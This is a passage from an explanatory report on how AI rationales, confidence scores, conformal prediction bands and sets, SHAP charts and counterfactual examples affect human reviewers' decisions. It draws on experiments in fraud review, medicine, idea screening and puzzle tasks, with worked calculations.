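Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down. Timing started only when the full text was on the screen, so the real delay was longer than the recorded one.

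A reader's own knowledge may limit this effect. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on an experiment in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin lesions from photographs. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if they also saw a language model's explanation. When the AI was right, the answer with an explanation helped them more than the answer alone.

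The physicians resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. AI help improved their accuracy by 25.8% without the explanation and 17.7% with it, but the difference was not significant. With the explanation, their confidence better matched whether they were right, which is useful if unsure physicians ask for a second opinion. The lay participants, by contrast, often became more confident in wrong answers.

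### Screening ideas with GPT-4

The best-known test of written rationales at work is *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, a team led by Harvard Business School researchers. They asked 228 people to screen 48 real entries to a global health competition. According to a UMass seminar announcement, 72 were experts and 156 were community screeners, though press reports call them all experienced evaluators. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some also saw a written rationale for the recommendation.

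Across 3,002 decisions, people with AI help, with or without written rationales, were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation than people without AI help. Compared with the recommendation alone, adding a rationale increased agreement, especially when the AI recommended rejection, but didn't improve the quality of decisions. People agreed more when a rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria, which suggests that they took coherent writing as a sign that the answer was correct.

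The researchers' view of rationales has become less favourable. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, interpreted overrides by people shown rationales as a sign of closer scrutiny. The later 2025 version found that both AI groups outperformed people working alone. The newest version, as described in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), finds that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a rationale. It argues that people read the rationale instead of checking the entry, which suppresses "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice.

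Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the newest version, adds that people working alone happened to agree with the AI's recommendations 54% of the time, while both AI groups agreed about 75% of the time. Most of the increase therefore came from seeing a recommendation at all. The rationales mainly changed which recommendations people followed. People who saw them let fewer weak ideas through but rejected more of the ideas that a panel of four experts would have passed.

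The panel's opinion is a reasonable standard for early screening, but nobody knows which ideas would have succeeded. At a bank, rejecting means holding a payment, so if written reasons make reviewers more willing to reject, they might stop more fraud but also block more honest customers. Okoone reports that the researchers think such caution may be appropriate in fraud detection. That makes sense where missed frauds cost more than wrongly rejected payments, as in the second fraud study.

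In *Did AI Get It Right?*, MIT Solve, the competition's organiser, considers letting AI filter out weaker applications automatically in future, but says it isn't ready to use AI-written rationales in feedback to applicants.

### A task where explanations helped people catch errors

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that language model explanations helped a great deal on one task and not at all on another. Their paper, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, reports three experiments with university students in science and technology subjects, who earned money for each correct answer.

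The first two experiments used RAVEN puzzles, in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing shape from eight options. In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a text by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected another model's answer.

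| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (out of 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved students' accuracy but not their confidence, while the explanation improved their confidence but not their accuracy. Explanations were no more helpful when the AI was wrong than when it was right. On puzzles where students had first disagreed with a wrong AI answer, their accuracy was about 34% both before and after they saw the explanation.

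In the second experiment, 100 students each solved ten harder puzzles, in five groups of 20. One group had no help and got 24.6% right. The others saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a text, a heatmap or the model's probability for each option. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. The four groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. Students who saw the language model's text corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, but the differences in correction rates among the groups just missed significance (p = 0.055).

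Cohen and colleagues also calculated the score students and the AI would have achieved together if a rule had chosen whose answer to use on each puzzle. The rule used the AI's answer when the AI's top two probabilities were more than 10 points apart, and otherwise used the answer of the student who had seen the probabilities. It would have scored 69.5%, better than any group of students, but nobody has tested it on new participants.

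The third experiment used LSAT questions, again with an AI that was right on six out of ten. Each group had 20 students.

| What students saw | Correct answers | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
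| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

As people who add rationale cards hope, the language model's explanations led students to follow more good advice and catch more bad advice. Students gained 24 points over the AI's answer alone, about 16 from following right answers and 8 from correcting wrong ones. They still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit the LSAT because its questions are verbal arguments, whereas readers have to translate a verbal explanation of a RAVEN puzzle back into shapes. Another possible reason is that the two language models received different instructions. The researchers asked Claude to explain its best choice for RAVEN, but they asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every LSAT option and presented the explanations unedited. If students saw all of these comments, those given a wrong answer also had a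 comment on the right one, which a normal rationale card doesn't provide.

The gain over the AI's answer alone is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is based on few questions. The AI made only four mistakes, and participants corrected them in 38 out of 80 cases instead of 22. The paper also reports the same test result for accuracy and error correction, which may be a copying error. No group answered the LSAT questions without AI, so the experiment can't fully establish complementary performance, although 72.5% accuracy is well above the AI's 60%.

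The two tasks also used different models, and both language models are now well behind the best available. The paper's current version concludes that "no single support strategy was consistently best". The LSAT result is encouraging for a bank mainly if its reviewers can check the stated reasons against information on the screen.

### Reading the explanation or the evidence

*Show me the evidence* examined how people use explanations and source documents when they have both. Its 208 online participants each saw eight factual claims, with an AI's verdict on whether each claim was true and a figure for how certain the AI was. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the figure. All participants could open the two documents on which the AI had based its verdict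 without leaving the page. They then chose whether to use the verdict or ask for more research.

Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong, whether its certainty was high or low, and whether or not they had an explanation. This is striking because the researchers had designed the task to draw attention to the AI. In early trials, people had read the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers added a five-minute limit and asked people whether to use the AI's verdict instead of asking whether the claim was true.

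People still used the documents less when they had a written explanation, although they went back to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. This is a sensible way to save time if people can recognize bad explanations, but it fails when a wrong verdict comes with a convincing one. Participants did find explanations more helpful when the AI was highly confident. The researchers had lightly edited the explanations for consistency, so a language model's raw output might have aroused more suspicion.

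The layout probably encouraged people to check. In an earlier question-answering study that the paper cites, the sources were links to other websites, and participants opened at least one only 22% to 28% of the time. A bank reviewer may face the same obstacle if the rationale is on screen but the customer's payment history is in another system.

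## Confidence scores and confidence bands

An organisation can check a confidence score against its own records by counting how often the model was right, whereas a reviewer can seldom check a written reason against the model. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, explanations brought no significant further improvement once people had a confidence score, so there is a case for giving the score space on the card that the SHAP chart would otherwise take.

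### What calibration means

Suppose a fraud model marks 100 recommendations as 90% sure, but only 70 are right. Its score is not calibrated, because the model is overconfident. If 98 were right, it would be underconfident. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes overconfidence as a well-known fault in modern neural networks.

One case can't show whether a confidence score is accurate, because the score is a probability and a payment is either fraudulent or not. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a weather service that forecasts a 70% to 80% chance of rain on 50 days in a year. Rain on 38 of those days (76%) would roughly match the forecasts, but rain on only 20 (40%) would be a reason to distrust them. Developers compare scores with outcomes in the same way for each range of scores, then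 average the differences, giving more weight to ranges with more cases. This average is called the expected calibration error.

Software can often correct confidence scores after a model is trained. One method, isotonic regression, adjusts the scores to match how often the predicted event happened in past cases, while keeping them in the same order. In Nizri and colleagues' rain model, it cut the calibration error from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8 and left accuracy almost unchanged at just under 80%.

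Calibration is especially important when one kind of mistake costs more than the other. In the second fraud study, approving a fraudulent payment cost 3 times its value, and rejecting a legitimate one cost 0.8 times its value. At those costs, a reviewer should reject any payment whose chance of fraud is above 0.8 ÷ (3 + 0.8), or 21%. If the model recommends approval with 90% confidence, the chance of fraud appears to be 10%, so the reviewer approves. But if the model is right only 70% of the time at that confidence level, the chance of fraud is 30%, and the reviewer should have rejected the payment.

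### When a calibrated score doesn't help

A model that is right 80% of the time and marks every payment 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't tell a reviewer which payments need a longer look. Even a score that does separate easy cases from hard ones may not improve decisions, because the reviewer may struggle with the same cases as the model. In this invented example, two reviewers are equally accurate on 100 payments, half of them easy for the model and half hard:

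| | 50 payments where the model is 94% sure | 50 payments where the model is 60% sure | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 47 right | 30 right | 77 |
| Reviewer A | 45 right | 27 right | 72 |
| Reviewer B | 32 right | 40 right | 72 |

Both reviewers use the score sensibly, following the model when its confidence is high and their own judgement when it is low. Reviewer B gets 47 + 40 = 87 right, which is complementary performance. Reviewer A gets 47 + 27 = 74, which is worse than following the model every time.

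A score that is calibrated on the model's data may also be wrong for cases where the reviewer knows something more. The model may be right about 80% of payments that look like the sofa purchase in its data, but it might be right about very few of those where the customer has rung to confirm the purchase. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that a reviewer with this kind of extra information can do worse by trusting a calibrated score. Ideally, the score would combine the reviewer's information with the model's data, but they note that organisations have only recently begun to get methods for checking whether their staff have relevant information that the model lacks.

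### Confidence scores compared with SHAP bars

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested confidence scores and explanations on the same task. They asked 72 online participants whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, and how common high incomes were among people who shared each fact. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw information about the AI, and chose whether to use their answer or the AI's.

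The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five ranges of model confidence between 50% and 100%, so participants saw far more low-confidence predictions than they would have in a random sample. The AI was right in about 75% of these cases and participants in about 65%.

Zhang and colleagues showed half their participants a confidence score, worded as how many times out of 10 the AI is right about similar people. Participants who saw the score switched to the AI's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others switched about equally often at every confidence level. The researchers call this better trust calibration, although they measured reliance rather than trust. The effect also appeared among participants who had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI without seeing its answer.

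The score didn't make final decisions more accurate. Like Reviewer A, participants were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, so their own judgement wasn't the better choice at any of them. The score made participants follow the AI more when its confidence was high, but they rarely disagreed with it in those cases anyway. The researchers had tried to give half the participants an advantage by withholding marital status from the model and telling them it was missing. But the model was nearly as accurate without it (83% against 84% in testing), so the extra fact gave participants little to add.

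A second experiment replaced the score with SHAP bars, because a doubtful prediction might produce a chart in which no bar stood out. Participants who saw the bars switched about equally often at every confidence level, much like those with no extra information, and their final decisions were no more accurate. The experiment compared nine people who saw the bars with nine who saw the score and nine who saw neither. These groups were large enough to show that the score affected switching more than the bars did, but far too small to rule out a moderate effect of the bars on accuracy.

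Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed the decisions of 242 people who had judged loan or job applications. When the AI was right, the odds of a correct decision were 2.8 times as high when the AI was very confident as when it was less confident. For people who saw only a summary of the model's general rules, that means about 73% correct instead of 49%. Everyone in the analysis saw the confidence score, though, so the AI's greater confidence about easier cases may explain part of the difference.

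Cau and Spano also looked at cases where the AI was both wrong and unsure. SHAP-style explanations seemed to reduce over-reliance among people who don't much enjoy hard thinking, but to increase it among people who do. This finding rests on 133 decisions and was barely significant (p = 0.04). The percentages are also unreliable, because the text reports that over-reliance fell from 28% to 11% in the first group, while the paper's table implies a fall from about 81% to 62% for job applications.

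### Does better calibration change what people do?

Nizri and colleagues tested whether people act differently when a score is calibrated. In one experiment, 150 people each saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, participants rated how likely they were to approve a loan, saw the predicted chance of repayment, and could then revise their rating. Different groups saw the raw scores, calibrated scores or altered versions of them.

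Calibration alone wasn't enough to bring people's decisions closer to the predictions. The researchers had expected a further obstacle, which comes from prospect theory, an account of how people judge risks by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Its formula for how a stated probability p feels is

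w(p) = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

where γ (gamma) sets the strength of the distortion. With the value the researchers used for Americans, 0.71, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 10% feels like about 17%. They therefore ran the formula approximately in reverse, so that the number on the screen would feel like the calibrated one. If people take 90% to mean 80%, the software shows 90% when the true chance is 80%.

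Decisions followed these corrected scores significantly more closely than any other version. Reported trust was about the same for all of them.

Following a forecast more closely doesn't always improve decisions. People in the rain experiment had no other information, but a fraud reviewer who follows the score more closely will also follow more of its mistakes. The corrected score is also deliberately miscalibrated, so a reviewer who applied the 21% rule to it would hold the wrong payments, and one who had learned the true rates from experience would be misled. Still, Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people decided more accurately when the AI appeared more confident than was warranted. An exaggerated score can help when people under-use good advice, but it is no longer the probability it appears to be.

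### Can people learn to correct a misleading score?

Calibration would matter less if reviewers could learn that an AI's "90%" confidence score means it is right 70% of the time. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether 200 people could learn what such scores meant over 50 trials each. In each trial, participants watched moving coloured dots for a second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the scores meant.

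| AI's confidence scores | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People adapted well to scores that were consistently too high or too low. With the overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. Reversed scores were much harder to adapt to, and 44% of the people who saw them were still right at most 60% of the time in the last 20 trials. Most of these people seem to have stopped using the score without working out that it was reversed.

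The conditions were unusually good for learning. The AI was wrong half the time, and people got feedback immediately. Its scores also separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of cases correctly. Fraud analysts get much slower feedback, and may never learn whether a payment they rejected was legitimate. Recalibrating the model is the safer choice for a bank, because its analysts don't have to learn how to interpret the scores.

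### How the AI's confidence changes people's own

To use a confidence score well, reviewers must compare it with their own confidence, which the score may also change. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to make 120 income predictions, first 40 alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80%. Participants were right about 64% of the time throughout.

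People's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it, and stayed closer in the final stage, without the AI. Just watching the AI decide changed their confidence about as much as taking its advice did. Feedback after each answer weakened the effect.

Moving towards the AI's confidence made most participants more overconfident. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 were already more confident than their accuracy justified, but less confident than the AI. More accurate people were slightly more confident in the first stage (a correlation of 0.17), but in the later stages this link was too weak to detect. When the AI acted as an adviser, people whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly rejected more of its answers, both right and wrong, and their final decisions were less accurate overall. A confidence score could therefore cause under-reliance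 by making reviewers too sure of themselves.

The experiment had no group that worked with an AI without a score, so it is less certain that the score caused people's confidence to align with the AI's. Practice or the presence of a helper might also raise confidence, and because most people started below the AI's level, any rise would look like alignment. The researchers reply that some people who began above the AI became less confident. This supports their explanation, but people with unusually high averages in one round tend to be closer to the middle in the next anyway.

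Uncertainty displays for language models can have different side effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers by GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw either one uncertainty figure for the whole answer, a figure for each reasoning step, or red shading on the words the model was least sure of. Participants could open linked sources or search the web.

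- **Shaded words** raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The rise was about six points both for right answers and for wrong ones.
- **Figures for each step** made people less sure of their own answers, but also less likely to open the links or search the web.
- **One overall figure** made people less sure of their own answers without significantly changing how often they agreed or checked.

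None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people who saw figures for each step felt able to judge reliability from the display and had less reason to look elsewhere. Relying on the display in this way would be risky, since language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers, and the researchers deliberately didn't select answers with accurate uncertainty figures. The shading can also mislead because it is based on the probability of each word, which can be low when two words would express the same true fact and high for every word of a false statement.

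### Building a confidence band from past errors

A common way to build a confidence band around a predicted quantity is split conformal prediction, which needs only the finished model and some past cases that its developers didn't use for training. (Errors on the training cases would be too small, because the model has already seen the answers.)

Say a hospital wants bands that contain the true length of stay 90% of the time, and has 19 past patients to work with.

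1. For each patient, it takes the difference between the predicted and the actual stay, ignoring whether the prediction was too long or too short.
2. It puts the 19 errors in order, from smallest to largest. The last three might be 2.2, 2.5 and 4.0 days.
3. It multiplies the target by the number of patients plus one, rounding up if necessary. Here 0.9 × 20 = 18, so it takes the 18th error, which is 2.5 days.
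4. It adds and subtracts this error from each new prediction. A patient with a predicted stay of 6 days gets a band of 3.5 to 8.5 days.

The "plus one" stands for the new patient. If this patient is like the others, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. In 18 of those places it is no bigger than the 18th past error, so the band contains the true stay. This proof doesn't depend on how the model works or how good it is, but a bad model gets wide bands.

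A higher target needs a wider band and sometimes more data. For 95%, the hospital would take the 19th error and get a band of 2 to 10 days. For 99%, it would need a 20th error, but it has only 19, so the only band that meets the target is infinitely wide. To get a finite band at 99%, it would need at least 99 past patients.

The argument holds only if new patients resemble past ones or, more exactly, if the order in which the cases arrived makes no difference, a condition called exchangeability. If the hospital opens a ward for more serious cases or starts sending people home earlier, the errors on past cases no longer apply, and the band may contain the true value far less than 90% of the time. Some versions of the method give more weight to relevant past cases or adjust the band as new outcomes arrive. Bellotti and Zhao still recommend testing the coverage on real cases, because a programming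 error can also break the guarantee.

### What the 90% applies to

A 90% confidence band is right 90% of the time on average over many cases, but that figure doesn't apply to each patient separately. Suppose a model predicts length of stay for 100 patients, of whom 80 have routine operations and 20 have complications, the cases a doctor worries about. If the band contains the true stay for 78 of the routine patients and 12 of those with complications, it is right for 90 of the 100. But it is right for 97.5% of the routine patients and only 60% of those with complications.

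In this simple version every patient also gets the same 2.5 days on either side, so the width doesn't show which predictions are more doubtful. Software can vary the width by dividing each past error by an estimate of how hard that patient's outcome was to predict, choosing the error from this scaled list, and multiplying it by the new patient's estimated difficulty. If the chosen error is 2 on this scale, a routine patient with a difficulty of 0.5 gets 1 day on either side, and a complicated one with a difficulty of 2 gets 4. A hospital can also build separate bands for groups of patients, but each group needs enough past cases of its own. Hullman and colleagues note that no method can guarantee 90% for every individual patient without further assumptions about the data.

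The 90% is also an average over all the sets of past patients that the hospital might have drawn. With only 19 past patients, one hospital's bands could easily contain the true value 83% or 96% of the time in the long run. Quadrupling the number of past patients roughly halves this variation.

Experts also mistake the coverage rate for a probability about the individual patient. Hullman and colleagues found published papers that describe the method as giving "personalized" uncertainty. Bellotti and Zhao state the guarantee correctly elsewhere, but they explain a 95% result for an imaginary patient as a 95% probability that he has one of two diseases. A reviewer who sees "90% band: 3.5 to 8.5 days" without explanation will almost certainly make the same mistake. A more accurate label would be "bands like this contain the actual stay for about 9 in 10 patients".

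### Shortlists instead of single answers

For categories, the equivalent of a band is a prediction set, a list of answers that should include the right one at a stated rate. The method is the same, except that the error for a past case is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If the 18th of 19 such errors is 0.85, the list for a new patient includes every disease with a probability of at least 15%. A longer list signals more doubt. For example, a patient with probabilities of 60% for disease B, 25% for D, 10% for A and 5% for C gets the list "B or D", while one with 97% for B gets only B.

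Fraud review has only two possible answers, so a set containing both "fraud" and "legitimate" shows only that the prediction is uncertain. Sets are more useful when there are many possible answers. A doctor who sees "disease B or D" can order a test to tell them apart. However, Hullman and colleagues point out that the set omits which disease is more likely, even though the model estimated this. For someone with no other information, a calibrated probability for each answer is more useful than a set.

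*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such lists on 450 online participants, 50 in each of nine groups. People named objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, identified emotions in online comments, or classified names in sentences. They either worked without the model's help or saw one of two lists: the model's three most likely answers or a conformal set. The researchers set both kinds of list to include the right answer equally often.

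| Task | Model's top answer right | Average length of conformal set | Set includes right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (20 options) | 83.3% | 1.7 | 94.1% |
| Emotions (10 options) | 67.2% | 2.5 | 91.8% |
| Names (10 options) | 91.1% | 1.8 | 98.2% |

On all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with the fixed lists of three, but they were generally no faster. They chose an answer from the set about as often as its stated rate. On the photographs, for example, they did so 95% of the time, and the stated rate was 94%.

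When the model was sure, the conformal set contained a single answer that people could copy, whereas a list of three always left them a choice. This advantage is separate from conveying doubt, and the sets helped most in these cases. No group saw the model's top answer with a confidence score, which many rationale cards already show, so we don't know whether the sets would have done better than that. On emotions, people with conformal sets were right 59% of the time, compared with 67% for the model alone. The model alone also did better on names, and people with sets beat it only on the photographs.

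How people use a list may matter as much as its length. Hullman and colleagues describe a 2024 image-labelling study by Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the income experiment). Some participants decided first, which at least made them form their own view, and then checked whether their answer was on the list. Others used the list to narrow the options before deciding.

Another approach is to forbid reviewers from choosing an answer outside the set. Straitouri and colleagues proposed this in 2023 but, as Cresswell and colleagues note, tested it only on simulated experts. A follow-up with real people compared free and restricted choice but didn't test whether the sets were better than no help. Restricting reviewers limits their errors when the set contains the correct answer, but prevents them from giving the correct answer when it doesn't. The restriction would also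 be hard to reconcile with the AI Act's requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard the output.

### Bands in front of hospital staff

In two studies, health workers saw confidence bands or similar displays, but neither study established that these improve decisions. Rollwagen and colleagues gave hospital staff forecasts with and without a display of the forecasts' uncertainty. Staff were significantly less confident in their decisions when they could see the uncertainty, whereas earlier studies had found that prediction intervals made people more confident and more willing to use advice. Rollwagen and colleagues think the difference may come from their specialised participants and setting.

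The drop in staff's confidence does not show whether the display helped or hurt. Lower confidence would be welcome if staff had been overconfident, but their confidence had no significant relation to how well they did the task. With so few participants, the researchers could also have missed a moderate relation.

*Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025) reports a survey of 42 nurses who looked at conformal bands for a system that monitors patients at home. The nurses found a cruder type of band unclear and of limited clinical value. The researchers conclude that their own narrower bands are interpretable and clinically useful. But the survey asked for opinions, and a nurse can find a graph clear and still misread what its 90% refers to. One nurse wanted more information on accuracy before using the graphs, and another wanted to see which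 factors had led to the result.

### Showing confidence and SHAP together

In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2025) tested the combination the second nurse asked for. They asked 112 online participants (120 according to the abstract) to make 16 income predictions, first alone and then with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the model's prediction, and a second also saw its confidence. A third saw both, plus a figure for how well the model recognises high and low earners in general. A fourth saw all of this plus two SHAP charts, one for the case and one for the model as a whole.

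SHAP made no detectable difference to accuracy once people had the confidence score. Only the group given just the prediction and confidence score did significantly better than both the model and its own unaided answers. The two groups given more information started out more accurate and so had less room to improve, which means this result isn't good evidence that the extra information did harm. In the groups given the score alone or with SHAP, people improved mainly when they were unsure and the model was confident.

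People learned about the model from the SHAP charts. In a test afterwards, 64% of the SHAP group could identify the most important input for a particular person, compared with nobody in the other groups. They were also better at predicting the model's answers and at saying which changes to a case would alter them. But they were no better at telling whether a given prediction was wrong, which is the reviewer's job. When both they and the model were confident, their accuracy fell by a small but statistically significant amount after they saw the model's help, and Papantonis and Belle suspect that they relied on it slightly too much. The SHAP group had passed a short test on how to read the charts, so ordinary reviewers might learn less.

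The third group's extra figure was the model's recall, the share of actual high earners that the model identifies. Papantonis and Belle treat it as precision, the share of "high earner" predictions that are right. If 20 people in a sample earn a high income and the model names only 10 people, all correctly, its recall is 50% but its precision is 100%. When participants were unsure and the model was confident, they switched to a "high earner" prediction 41% of the time with the recall figure and 57% without it. Those who saw the figure may have rejected good advice because they mistook recall for precision.

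### Bands on the prediction and bands on the SHAP bars

A card could also put a band around each SHAP bar, but reviewers would need to know that it shows a different kind of uncertainty from the band around the prediction. Suppose the average patient stays 4.5 days, the model predicts 6 for this one, and SHAP attributes 1 day of the difference to age and half a day to an infection. The band of 3.5 to 8.5 days around the prediction shows how far the actual stay might be from 6. A band of 0.8 to 1.2 days around the bar for age might show how much the bar would change if KernelSHAP ran again with a different sample, which would leave the prediction at 6 days.

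More computation narrows the band around the SHAP bar but not the band around the prediction, which is wide because similar patients stay in the hospital for different lengths of time.

Papantonis and Belle cite two proposals for showing how uncertain an explanation is, by Chiaburu and colleagues (2024) and Salvi and colleagues (2025). The proposal by Salvi and colleagues would give users an estimate of how much to trust each explanation. That could stop a reviewer from reading meaning into the order of two bars whose bands overlap. But a doctor who sees narrow bands around every bar could also take them as a sign that the prediction is right, for example that the patient will be home on day six.

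## Counterfactual examples

The last item on the sofa card is a counterfactual example, which shows that the model would have let the same payment through if it had come from a familiar phone. Anyone with access to the model can check this by entering the altered payment and reading the score. A reviewer can still draw wrong conclusions from a correct example, partly because the software chose it from many possible examples.

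### How the software finds one

In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old loan applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in a current account. A bank's model rejects the application, and the bank advises the applicant to raise the balance to $14,000.

To find an example like this, software looks for the smallest change that moves the case across the decision threshold. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, write the search as

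min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the real case and x′ is the altered one. The search changes x′ and leaves the model alone.
- f(x′) is the model's score for the altered case, and y′ is the target score, such as the threshold for approval.
- (f(x′) − y′)² is the squared gap between the two, which is zero when the altered case hits the target.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the real case and the altered one.
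- λ (lambda) sets how much the gap counts compared with the distance.

Suppose the applicant scores 0.3, approval takes 0.5, and the nearest approved case is at a distance of 2. The squared gap between the scores is 0.04. If λ is 10, the penalty for changing nothing is 0.4, which is less than the distance of 2, so the search leaves the application unchanged. Raising λ to 1,000 increases that penalty to 40, and the search then moves nearly all the way to the approved case. The software therefore repeats the search with a larger λ each time until the score is close enough to the target.

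Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance as a first choice:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

For each input k, the software divides the size of the change by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is how far a typical person's value is from the median. This puts dollars and years on a common scale. The software then adds up the results for all the inputs, as shown by the Σ.

Wachter and colleagues find counterfactual examples with the kind of optimiser used to train neural networks, which needs a score that changes smoothly. Tree models' scores jump, so the software package DiCE offers a genetic algorithm for them, which repeatedly alters a pool of candidate examples and keeps the best.

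### Many correct answers

Several different changes would usually get the applicant a loan, and the distance formula decides which one counts as nearest. In this invented case, the MAD is $5,000 for balances and $10,000 for incomes, and each of three changes would be enough:

| Change | Distance as defined above | Distance with each term squared |
|---|---|---|
| Balance +$10,000 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Income +$24,000 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
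| Balance +$5,000 and income +$12,000 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The first formula selects the higher balance. The second selects two smaller changes because squaring penalises large ones. If the MAD for balances were $4,000, the higher balance would have a distance of 2.5 under the first formula, which would then select the higher income.

Wachter and colleagues show the same effect with a model that predicts law students' first-year grades. One Black student had a college grade average of 3.3, an admission test score of 28 and a below-average prediction. They asked what would have made the prediction average. With plain squared differences, the answer was a grade average of 5.3, a test score of 28.9 and being white. That grade average is impossible on the usual four-point scale, and it came up because the formula weighted a one-point change in grade average the same as a one-point change in test score.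 With the MAD formula, the answer was an unchanged grade average of 3.3, a test score of 33.5 and being white.

The change of race shows that the model's prediction for this student depends on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because each example shows only some of what the prediction depends on.

The sofa payment has at least two counterfactuals. It would pass if it came from a familiar phone, and it would also pass, with a score of 25, if it came from the new phone but the amount were ordinary. A reviewer who sees only the first may conclude that the amount doesn't matter and check only the phone.

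The search can also return different examples depending on where it starts. Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points, keep the best result, and suggest offering the others as alternatives. Someone has to decide how many examples to show and which inputs may change. It makes sense to hold age fixed in examples for an applicant, while the most useful example for a reviewer may be one that changes a fact the reviewer can check.

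### What the applicant assumes

The loan applicant plans to earn $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Günther and colleagues point out that this plan relies on the model behaving sensibly near the example. The applicant assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that being two years older and earning more won't matter. The applicant may also assume that similar people would get the same advice.

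None of this follows from the counterfactual, which describes a single point. A model could give these invented results:

| Age | Income | Balance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | $50,000 | $14,000 | Approved |
| 32 | $50,000 | $16,000 | Rejected |
| 34 | $55,000 | $14,000 | Rejected |

The bank's advice is correct, but the applicant's plan could still fail. This can happen with a random forest because its trees divide the data at different points, so the approved cases can form small, isolated regions. Günther and colleagues give the example of a forest that predicts whether people have a high income. If a person works slightly more hours than the counterfactual suggests, the forest again predicts a low income.

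A bank may well use a better-behaved model, but the applicant can't tell from the advice. An explanation card would state how far the advice holds. The sample card by Günther and colleagues is for a different applicant, who has no savings and would get a loan with savings of 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that:

- the advice holds for any savings above 100 marks, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account
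- housing and other loans don't affect the prediction
- changes in other facts, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may affect it
- the same advice works for similar applicants under 26.5 years old.

Few applicants would guess that opening a checking account could undo the advice, so the first statement is probably the most valuable.

The software gets these limits from a decision tree. Each test on the path to an approval sets a limit on one input, and together the limits form a box in which the tree approves every case. To find who else can use the advice, the software moves this box back by the suggested change and looks for overlap with the rejected cases. For example, if the tree approves balances of $12,000 to $20,000 and rejects those below $6,000, adding $10,000 works for anyone who starts with $2,000 to $6,000.

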